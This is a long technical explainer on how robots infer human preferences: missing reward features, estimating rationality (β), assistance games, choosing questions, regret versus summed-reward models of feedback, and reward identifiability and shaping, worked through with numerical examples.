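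Suppose the designer of the cup-carrying robot forgot about laptops. The robot has one feature for time and another for closeness to the person, and the detour happens to pass the person's chair. The robot considers two explanations: the person may care only about speed, or may also like having the cup nearby, enough to make the detour worth 2 more than the short path. The probabilities of a detour are 0.27 under the first explanation and 0.88 under the second, as in the original example. One detour raises the probability that the person likes the cup nearby from 0.5 to 0.77, and three detours raise it to 0.97. The robot becomes more confident in the wrong explanation with each detour it sees. If the person then moves the laptop next to the chair, the robot will carry coffee over it.

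Mehta and Losey saw the same thing in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, where they simulated 500 people who judged a robot's movements by its height above a table and its distances from a bowl and a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then compared ten pairs of movements. A robot that used all three features learned well. When one feature was missing, the robot's performance got worse as it received more comparisons, because it attributed every answer to the other two.

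### Detecting that nothing on the list fits

Bobu and colleagues use β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better action, as a warning sign that the listed features may not explain the person's behaviour. Their robot estimates β along with the weights instead of treating it as fixed. The estimate is high if some combination of the features explains what the person does, and low if none does, because the person's choices then look random whatever the weights are.

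Suppose the robot in the cup example has time as its only feature and assumes that people dislike delays. It initially gives equal probability to β values of 0.01, 1 and 10, for which the probability of a detour is almost 0.5, 0.27 and practically zero, respectively. A single detour raises the probability that β is 0.01 from 0.33 to 0.65, and three detours raise it to 0.86. This is good reason to suspect that the person cares about something other than time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should then stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives only occasional corrections could ignore them and carry on.

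They tested the warning sign by asking 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. Distance from the body was not one of the three features, and the robot's confidence was correctly low for all 19 combinations of weights. But when people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot concluded from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. The robot in the cup example made the same kind of mistake about the chair. A high β shows only that a listed feature fits the behaviour, and a feature can fit because it happens to vary with the one the person cares about.

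Corrections need a quicker method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

estimated β = k ÷ [2λ × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²)],

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's height but none for its tilt, and a person twists the cup upright. The twist also lowers the cup slightly, but a light push downwards would have lowered it just as much, so as a way to lower the cup the twist looks clumsy. If the actual push has size 2, the estimate of β is nearly ten times as high when the smallest sufficient push is 1.9 as when it is 0.5.

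To interpret these estimates, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. From these recordings, the robot can calculate the probability that a listed feature explains a new push. It then scales down its usual weight update according to this probability, so it learns almost nothing from a push that the listed features are unlikely to explain.

Another 12 people compared this robot with one that learned from every push. The robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret when the feature they wanted to correct was missing, and regret did not differ significantly when the feature was present. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β, but they did not feel that it understood the task any better. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push learns nothing from it about the missing feature, such as the tilt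 of a cup.

A low β can also mean that the person is careless, or that people don't choose in the way the noisily rational model assumes, and the method cannot distinguish these causes from a missing feature. It also works less well with longer lists of features, because some combination of them will fit almost any single demonstration. Adding features to avoid omissions therefore makes any remaining omissions harder to detect, and Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a long list would need many varied demonstrations to discover one.

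### Learning features, or doing without them

People can also teach a robot a feature it lacks. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot learns a new feature when its existing ones cannot explain what a person does. The person guides the arm through several feature traces, movements that show how the feature changes, for example from directly above the laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from these traces, and the robot then learns its weight in the usual way. This takes some effort. For an earlier paper on the method, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an expert who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each simple feature and 40 for each complex one, and the researchers trained the networks on samples of these. If the designer had included distance from the laptop as a feature, a single detour might have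 been enough. But the robot can reuse a learned feature in later tasks.

Mehta and Losey don't use features. Their robot trains three small neural networks to give each state a score between −1 and 1, and averages the three scores. When a person demonstrates a path, a program produces many slightly bent versions of it. The networks learn to score the original above these versions, using the noisily rational formula for a choice between two options.

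A correction should also score higher than the part of the movement it replaced. If the person ranks several movements, the networks learn to rank them in the same order. The robot then searches for the path with the highest total score.

This method's assumption is reasonable for corrections, but it can mislead the robot when it learns from demonstrations. When someone demonstrates the detour, some of the bent paths pass closer to the laptop and others stay further away. The networks learn to score both kinds lower than the demonstrated path, although the person would probably be just as happy with a slightly wider detour.

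Mehta and Losey compared their method with two others by having simulated people teach a real robot arm. One of the others, similar to that of Jain and colleagues, used only the features it started with, while the other could learn missing features from traces. The tasks were to stay close to a table, to avoid a laptop and to keep a cup upright. Each robot received 20 demonstrations and corrections in total, and the method that learned features also received ten traces for each missing feature. When the robots started with every relevant feature, Mehta and Losey's method did no better than the others on any task, and did worse than both at keeping the cup upright. When the only feature was distance from the goal, it beat both on the laptop and cup tasks. On the table task, it beat the method that learned features but was not significantly better than the other. When the robots started with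 no features, it beat both methods on every task.

A flexible model was therefore somewhat less accurate when the designer had listed the right features, but the gain was larger when the list was incomplete. The model did not always need much data from people. In a study with 15 participants, each person spent about ten minutes teaching the arm a task with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The arm's regret was lower on average than with three other methods that started without features. These tasks were fairly simple, though, and the networks also learned from comparisons generated from the bent paths, which far outnumbered those the participants had made. A robot learning several preferences at once would probably need more input.

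Even without features, the designer has to decide what to include in the description of each state. Unless it includes the laptop's position, the networks can't learn to keep the cup away from the laptop, only from the part of the table where the laptop stood during the lessons. The method also assumes that people's input is right on average. In Mehta and Losey's example, someone cannot reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short of where the cup should go, and the robot would learn that this person wants the cup left halfway.

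### Language models as a source of likely preferences

A language model might supply considerations the designer forgot, because people have written a lot about everyday things such as coffee and laptops. Merker and colleagues' robot already takes part of its prior from such a model. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested how well language models, including some that can interpret video, infer a user's preferences from a few examples of behaviour.

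The benchmark contains 290 preferences about how to perform an action, where to put things or what order to do tasks in. In each test, the model receives three recordings of a simulated person doing household tasks, then a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new scene. The recordings reflect several preferences, and the model must infer which one is relevant to the instruction. The main experiments covered preferences about placement and order.

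GPT-5.5 did best, naming the right preference 85% of the time when given written descriptions of the recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to interpret the video itself, was right 58% of the time. Without the recordings, the two models scored 50% and 23%, so the recordings helped. Newer models may do better.

Most of GPT-5.5's improvement came from preferences about order, where the recordings raised its accuracy from 19% to 78%. For preferences about placement, they raised it only from 82% to 92%. Without the recordings, the model had to rely on the instruction, the scene and its general knowledge, so its 82% accuracy suggests that most of the placement preferences in the benchmark were easy to guess from convention. The average may hide poor results for people with unusual preferences, such as one simulated person who wants fruit put on the bed.

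Xu and colleagues also measured how many steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct each plan. For placement preferences, the correct plans had about 16 steps. GPT-5.5's plans were wrong by 6.1 steps on average when it planned directly from the recordings, by 2.4 when it first described the preference in words, and by 0.1 when the researchers gave it the preference. It could therefore satisfy placement preferences almost perfectly when it didn't have to infer them. Preferences about order were harder, and its plans were wrong by 9.8 steps out of about 36 even when the researchers gave it the preference.

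The prompt listed all the possible preferences and told the model to choose one. The test therefore measures how well a model recognises a preference on a list, but not whether it would notice one the designer had left out. A program with fixed rules also generated the simulated people's actions from their preferences, so the model did not have to separate what they wanted from their mistakes.

General knowledge of this kind acts as a prior, which helps the robot understand people with common preferences sooner but makes it slower to understand everyone else. Suppose a language model's knowledge of coffee and keyboards leads the robot to start with a probability of 0.9, rather than 0.5, that the person cares about the laptop. One detour then raises the probability to 0.97, whereas a robot starting at 0.5 needs three detours to get there. But if the person cares only about speed and takes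 the short path, the probability is still 0.59 after one trip and 0.19 after two. A robot starting at 0.5 would be down to 0.14 after one trip.

A language model that proposed its own list could still be an improvement, because it would give some probability to laptops, papers and many other things that a designer might forget. A robot can never learn that people care about something if it gives that possibility a prior probability of zero. But the assumption about what people want would then be in the training data, where it is harder to inspect than in a list of three features.

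According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people need shared assumptions about rational behaviour to understand one another. The training data may also contain these assumptions, and a language model could plausibly learn them from the many texts in which people discuss each other's wishes and mistakes. It would then have the outside assumption that the impossibility theorem requires, but it would infer whether a smoker really wants to smoke from what other people have written about smokers.

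## Asking people as well as watching them

A robot can ask its owner whether they care about the laptop instead of guessing from other people's writing. Asking can settle things that more watching would not. For example, if someone carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, the robot can ask whether they don't mind how close the cup gets or were too busy to control it.

People also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them, and a robot that ignores this can misread what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate too long. People's answers to questions change too. *Influencing Humans to Conform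 to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed that their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model teaching and learning as a game between a person and a robot. They call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is also known as an assistance game. At the start, the person's reward function is drawn at random from a set of possibilities. Both players know how likely each possibility was, but only the person sees which one was drawn. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function.

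The robot's aim is to get the person as much reward as possible, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee rather than want coffee itself. Because the person and the robot share this reward, both have a reason to communicate. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the person has an incentive to act informatively because this makes the robot more helpful. The robot has a reason to ask a question whenever the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to justify the trouble of asking.

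Solving the game means finding the pair of policies that earns the most reward on average. This is usually very hard when players have private information, because each must allow for everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this game is simpler, because the only private information is a reward function that never changes. The best policies can depend on only the current state and the probability the robot assigns to each possible reward function. The problem is still hard, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a way to compute exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. In its example, a person and a robot prepare a meal together, but only the person knows which meal they want.

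### Paperclips and staples

In this game, the person should sometimes choose an action that isn't the best for them at the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At first, it assigns equal probability to every value of θ.

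Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. If the robot expects people to act like that, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It then does best by acting on the average of the remaining values, 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

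| Person makes | Worth to the person | Robot then makes | Worth to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.10 on the robot's. In the game's solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit both options are equally good, because a staple is then worth 51/92, so 92 staples are worth 51.

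The average benefit is small. If every θ is equally likely, only 11% of people fall within this range, and the average total rises from 69.0 to 69.3. The example proves that the individually best action isn't always the best lesson, but it doesn't show that the difference matters much.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit from teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. A person who only maximised their own reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A person who also tried to teach visited a second good area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly lower regret after the teaching demonstrations, even though it still assumed the person was acting only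 for their own immediate benefit.

In this experiment, the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned. Real people may not, and they could mislead the robot if they misjudge how it learns. For example, a person might swing the cup in an exaggerated arc to draw attention to the laptop, and the robot might infer that they like wide arcs.

### When people don't know what they want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution assumes both players follow a coordinated plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". A more basic objection is that people may not know their own reward function. An owner might tell a robot that they want their coffee as quickly as possible, and confirm this when the robot asks if they are sure, while picturing an ordinary trip across an empty table. A robot that assumes its owner knows the whole reward function will treat the confirmation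 as final and carry the cup over a laptop.

A more cautious robot would assume that people have clear preferences only about familiar situations, and that what they say is a simplification. It would ask the owner about cases where speed conflicts with other things they might value. This can reveal concerns the owner forgot to mention, but sometimes the owner will have no view until the robot asks. The question then helps to create the preference, so the assistance game no longer has a fixed θ for the robot to discover. This problem weakens the mathematical argument for assistance games more than the practical argument for asking questions, since the behaviour of someone who is unsure what they want will probably also be a poor guide to their preferences.

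### How a robot chooses a question

A robot can't ask about everything, so it needs a way to compare questions. Researchers often have it ask for comparisons. In Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, the robot picks the pair of movements with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer.

The robot measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. In the cup example, the robot at first gives each kind of person a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose it asks whether the person prefers the detour or the short path. The answer "the detour" has a probability of 0.57 and would leave 0.78 bits of uncertainty. The answer "the short path" would leave 0.58 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of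 each answer, is 0.70 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.30 bits on average.

The table compares this question with two others, using β = 1.

| Choice | Person who cares about the laptop picks the first | Person who cares only about speed picks the first | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, or short path over the laptop | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.30 bits |
| Path around the laptop, or an equally quick path over it | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
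| Quick path or slow path, both far from the laptop | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 bits |

The second question is less informative than the first, even though it seems to isolate the laptop, because a person who cares only about speed has to answer it at random. The third is uninformative because both kinds of person answer it the same way.

Bıyık reports that this method used data ten times more efficiently than the methods available at the time. It also lets people answer that two movements are about the same, and includes a rule for when to stop asking. But each comparison provides little information, so a robot may need more comparisons than demonstrations. People also have to watch two movements before each answer. When they instead commented in words on a single movement, the robot learned almost twice as fast as from comparisons.

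### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot can also choose questions by looking for gaps in what people have already shown it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot measure how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, such as the distance to a laptop, the person probably wasn't attending to it. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the others, and it does the opposite for the original demonstrations.

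In one experiment, twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers had told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot try the task, or were told which feature the robot was unsure about. When participants were told the feature, their new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of movements by about 2% of the range between the worst and best available. In the other two conditions, the new demonstrations made its choices slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant.

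Most of this improvement seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When it gave every feature the same β, demonstrations that followed an explanation made its choices worse too. When it used the different values of β in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the assumption that people were attending to the laptop is justified only if the robot asked them to. Asking therefore helps partly by giving the robot information about how to interpret the response. Participants did not find the explanation condition significantly less work. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

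A person who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the robot asks for comparisons instead. It keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, but discards what it learned about the neglected ones and treats every weight on them as equally likely. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. It then chooses the comparison with the highest information gain, which is usually about a neglected feature.

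In simulations, this starting belief improved performance by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a robot that kept everything it had inferred from the demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the simulated person had neglected two features.

Merker and colleagues then tested the new starting belief and the explanations separately and together. Each of 12 participants answered ten comparisons on each of two tasks under all four combinations. The new starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. Participants reported much less physical effort than people in the earlier study who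 had given demonstrations after an explanation, but not significantly less work overall.

In both user studies, the researchers assigned the goals and told the robot which feature people had neglected. The studies therefore show that good questions help when the robot already has this information, but not how well it would identify what people have neglected when expressing their own preferences.

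Directing people's attention to one feature can also hide how much it matters to them relative to others. Someone thinking only about the laptop will choose the detour however long it takes, so the robot can't easily learn how much delay they would accept. In simulations where the person had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance declined as it asked more questions. One participant in the comparison study wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

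### Learning from a partner's actions and button presses

Questions interrupt people, but a robot can also learn what people like from how they work with it. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed PIE, a method that combines what people tell the robot with what they do. A robot passes pizza ingredients to a person, who assembles the pizza and can press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action. Both know which pizza they are making, but only the person knows what order they want the ingredients in and how many they want on the shared workspace at once.

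PIE treats each of the person's actions as a noisily rational choice from the actions available at that moment. It takes approval of a robot action as evidence that the action was better than the alternatives, and disapproval as evidence that an alternative would have been better. It then searches for the preference weights that make all of this evidence most probable. This assumes that the same weights explain both what people do and what they want the robot to do. The assumption fails for someone who carelessly carries their own coffee over a laptop but would hate to see a robot do so.

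In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, combining actions and buttons gave an average error in the weights of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. Candon and colleagues then recorded 21 people, each making three pizzas with a real robot according to a preference they had picked from a list. The researchers ran the learning methods on the recordings afterwards.

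| Evidence from the 21 participants | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflicted with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | 0.85 | 36% |
| Actions alone | 0.91 | 33% |
| Buttons alone | 1.01 | 47% |

The type of evidence had no statistically significant effect on the error (p = 0.07), so Candon and colleagues describe the result only as a trend. Actions alone led to the fewest conflicts, so it is unclear whether adding the buttons helped. The simulated people had always pressed the right button after each robot action, whereas real people can press the wrong button or none. The robot also had only three pizzas to learn from instead of ten. The results do suggest that a robot learning only from the buttons would have missed useful evidence in people's actions.

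### How people judge part of a movement

Answers are behaviour too, so a robot needs a human model to interpret them. The usual model for comparisons between two short clips of behaviour assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that people judge each clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, then

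regret of a clip = best value attainable from its start − (reward during the clip + best value attainable from its end).

Both models use the noisily rational formula, but one applies it to the summed reward and the other to minus the regret. The models agree if both clips start in the same situation and show the whole task to its end, again provided actions have predictable results. They can disagree about shorter clips. Suppose a person who cares about the laptop sees two clips of the arm carrying a cup. In the first, the arm heads straight for the laptop, and the clip ends when it is too late to turn. In the second, the arm takes the detour, and the clip includes all the extra time but not the arrival. The best possible value from the start is −1, the value of the detour.

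| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best value from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the laptop | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Along the detour | −1 | 0 | 0 |

This person prefers the first clip with probability 0.73 if people judge by summed reward, and the second with probability 0.88 if they judge by regret. Suppose the person judges by regret and chooses the second clip. A robot that assumes summed reward can't attribute that choice to the laptop, because the cup doesn't pass over it in either clip. The only difference it can use is the extra time, so it will infer that the person likes delays.

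Knox and colleagues also prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers are enough to identify the best behaviour. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes a particular link between rewards and answers. If people judge by summed reward, even unlimited answers can leave the best behaviour undetermined. For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points were added to the reward for every step, the robot would gain 1 point per step instead and would do best by never reaching the goal. But if the clips are equally long, this change adds the same amount to both totals, so it wouldn't affect people's answers.

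To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online. Participants first learned a game in which they steered a delivery van, including what it gained or lost from coins, roadblocks and collisions with sheep. They then compared pairs of short clips. On average, the regret model gave about 57% probability to the answer the person chose, the summed-reward model gave 54%, and guessing would give 50%. (These figures are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69.)

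The regret model also learned good reward functions from fewer answers. It led to nearly optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model with sets of about 18 to 90 answers, and both models always did with sets of about 180 or more. The regret model therefore seems better for this game, but it still predicted individual answers poorly. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. It is also harder to use, because the robot has to work out the best attainable values for every reward function it considers.

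### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge as a chosen model assumes, rather than looking for a model that fits how people already judge. Their study, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, used the same kind of delivery game. They displayed the summed reward or regret of each clip, trained people to calculate one of these quantities, or reworded the question. The reworded question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret. The control groups saw no extra numbers, received no such training and answered a neutral question.

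The groups in the display experiment had 39 to 43 people each, and those in the other experiments had nine or ten. The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended model significantly better than the control group's did, and whether the robot then learned better reward functions.

| Method | Intended model | Answers fitted it better | Learned rewards were better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
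| Displaying the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers only tested whether the idea could work in principle, because nobody could calculate them for a person whose reward function is unknown. Training worked well in the game where people had learned it, but in a new game, training in regret had no clear effect on their answers. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. In another version, where tunnels moved the van to random places, one question was meant to encourage a third way of judging clips but significantly shifted people's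 answers towards regret. So small changes in wording can affect answers in ways researchers don't intend.

The results for the learned rewards are weaker evidence, because the researchers judged them from performance curves without significance tests. Training people to use summed reward also made their answers fit that model, but the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's failure to identify the best behaviour. Training people to follow a model doesn't help if answers that fit the model leave out what the robot needs to know.

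Training could improve the measurement of people's preferences, or it could change the preferences themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people turn their reward function into answers. This fairly describes their experiments, because they had already taught participants what a coin or a sheep was worth, and the training showed them how to apply that knowledge. It was much like explaining a survey question so that everyone understands it the same way.

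An owner at home has no such list of rewards. If the robot asks only about immediate outcomes, the owner may stop thinking about a spill that would happen after the clip ends. If they have never decided how much delay they would accept to protect the laptop, the feedback on their practice answers may determine what they decide. The experiments could not detect this, because everyone's reward function was fixed from the start.

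Researchers could test whether training only improves measurement by letting people use their own preferences and randomly assigning them to training in summed reward or in regret. They would then learn reward functions from each group's answers, using the model that group was trained on. If training only improves measurement, both groups' reward functions should recommend much the same behaviour, at least where both models can identify it. Until someone runs such a test, robot designers have good reason to explain what their questions mean, but less reason to train people until their answers fit the model.

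## Whether watching people in more situations settles what they want

Questions take up people's time, so a robot could instead keep watching the same person in new situations until only one reward function fits what they do. This requires a correct human model. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no number of situations is enough without one. So suppose the person really is noisily rational, and the robot knows their β, their discount γ and where each action is likely to lead.

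### What one setting leaves open

With β = 1, the frequencies of a noisily rational person's choices satisfy

log(P(a | s) ÷ P(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s. As Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal only these differences. Each Q also combines the reward for the action itself with the rewards that follow, and the choices don't show how much comes from each. Someone who often walks to the kitchen may enjoy the walk or may want something there.

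Many reward functions therefore lead to identical behaviour. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states the action may lead to. The person will act exactly as before. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied such changes in 1999, and researchers call them reward shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for noisily rational people, these are the only other reward functions that fit. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. One unknown per state remains, however long the robot watches.

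Suppose someone drives a powered wheelchair between a living room, A, and a kitchen, B. At each step they can stay where they are or go through the door. They get a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 for any other action, and γ = 0.9. Let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. The altered reward for going from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the other altered rewards are calculated the same way. The table also gives the long-run value of each action if the person makes the best choices afterwards.

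| Action | True reward | Altered reward | Long-run value, true | Long-run value, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

Under either reward function, the best plan is to stay in A and to return there from B. The altered function gives a reward of 9 for entering B, but later penalties cancel it exactly. The penalty is 10 for leaving B one step later, or 1 per step for staying there forever, and each comes to 9 after discounting. Under either function, a noisily rational person with β = 1 would have an 84% chance of staying when in A and a 67% chance of returning when in B.

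A wheelchair that had learned the altered reward function could drive itself without trouble until the door jammed. Trying to go through the door from A would then leave it in A. Each push would still earn 9, and the wheelchair would never incur the penalties because it would never reach the kitchen. Pushing for ever would be worth 90 and staying put only 10, so it would keep pushing. Its user would get 0 instead of 10 under the true reward function.

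The altered reward is harmful because it attaches the 9 to pushing the door, although that number depends on where the door used to lead. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping does no harm in any environment if the added term depends on the state the person actually reaches. Pushing a jammed door would then add 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The method that let Fu and colleagues' four-legged robot learn a new way to crawl uses this idea. According to Rawat and Rust, the method learns a reward and a separate shaping term, then discards the shaping term before moving to a new environment.

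### Predictions that hold anyway

A robot doesn't always need to resolve this ambiguity. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025) prove that every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount stay the same. Under both reward functions in the example, always staying is worth 10 and always going through the door is worth 0 for someone who starts in A. For someone who starts in B, the altered reward function makes every policy worth 10 less, so the differences are unchanged. The robot can use the logarithm of how often the person takes each action as a stand-in for the reward and still compare policies correctly.

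The robot can also predict what the person will do if an option disappears. Suppose the door loses its handle on the kitchen side, so that anyone who enters the kitchen (B) has to stay there. Under the true reward function, entering B is now worth 0. Under the altered one, entering B earns 9 at once and then loses 1 per step, so it is also worth 0. Staying in A is worth 10 under both, so the robot correctly predicts that the person will be more reluctant to enter the kitchen.

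A missing handle removes an option, whereas a jammed door leaves the option available but changes its outcome. Van der Laan and colleagues show that comparisons between policies generally become ambiguous again when the transition probabilities or the discount change. This is a serious limitation for robots because a robot that takes over a job usually changes the transition probabilities. For example, a robot arm may be more likely than its owner to spill a full cup. The reliable predictions are therefore more useful for anticipating what the owner will do next than for deciding what the robot should do in the owner's place.

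### Assuming part of the reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state, which supplies the one number missing for each state. Sometimes there is a natural choice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction online, in which Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who quits a story gets nothing more from it. In the wheelchair example, a designer could assume that going through the door is worth 0 in itself, and then only the true reward function fits.

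But Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one fits the observed behaviour just as well. Suppose the designer instead assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both rooms. The robot will infer that leaving A is worth −10 and leaving B is worth 9. These values reproduce all the user's choices. If the door then jams from the kitchen side, the robot will predict that a user in B pushes it almost every time. In fact the user would push half the time, because they would have no reason to prefer pushing to waiting.

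Van der Laan and colleagues show that the designer can fix the average reward over several actions in each state, instead of the reward for a single action, and that this average could come from separate records that include rewards.

Looser assumptions can be enough for a particular prediction. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that uses upper and lower limits on rewards to narrow down predictions without determining the rewards. Suppose the designer is confident that every action in the wheelchair example is worth between −1 and 1. Many reward functions still fit, but under all of them a user in A prefers staying to pushing a jammed door by at least 0.1. The designer could therefore program the wheelchair not to push in that case, without knowing exactly what the user wants.

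Another approach is to assume that people care only about which state they are in, not what they do there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which one setting then determines the reward up to a constant. The two rooms meet this condition, because a shaping term is the same for both actions in A only if h(A) = h(B). The assumption is often wrong for robots that help people, since many preferences concern how someone does a task. It is also wrong for the wheelchair user, who gets a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 for leaving it.

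All these remedies require knowing how much a person discounts the future. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices don't reveal this without further restrictions, so a robot can mistake impatience for not wanting the later outcome.

### Watching the same person behind a jammed door

If the robot can watch its user deal with the jammed door, it can also tell the two reward functions apart. Staying in A and pushing the door now lead to the same place, so what follows is the same and the choice depends only on their immediate rewards. With β = 1, the user stays in A 73% of the time under the true reward function, but would do so only about once in 3,000 times under the altered one. The robot can rule out the altered function after a few observations, and with enough of them it can rule out every h for which h(A) and h(B) differ. If h(A) and h(B) are equal, shaping only adds the same constant to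 every reward, which never affects behaviour here.

Cao and colleagues prove that two settings determine a person's reward function up to a constant if the reward function is the same in both and the effects of actions differ enough between them. The effects differ enough if the only shaping terms common to both settings are constants.

Meeting this condition may not help much in practice. Suppose the door only sticks one time in a hundred. The two settings still determine the reward function, but the user would go through the door 15.7% of the time with the true reward function and 16.7% with the altered one, so it would take thousands of observations to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues make the general point that when two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

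The users also have to understand the new setting. Someone who pushes a jammed door may only be finding out that it is jammed, and a robot that assumes they already know will infer that they like pushing. Users must also choose as reliably as before. If a jammed door makes people careless, the robot will mistake their lower β for a weaker preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that choices alone can't separate the two.

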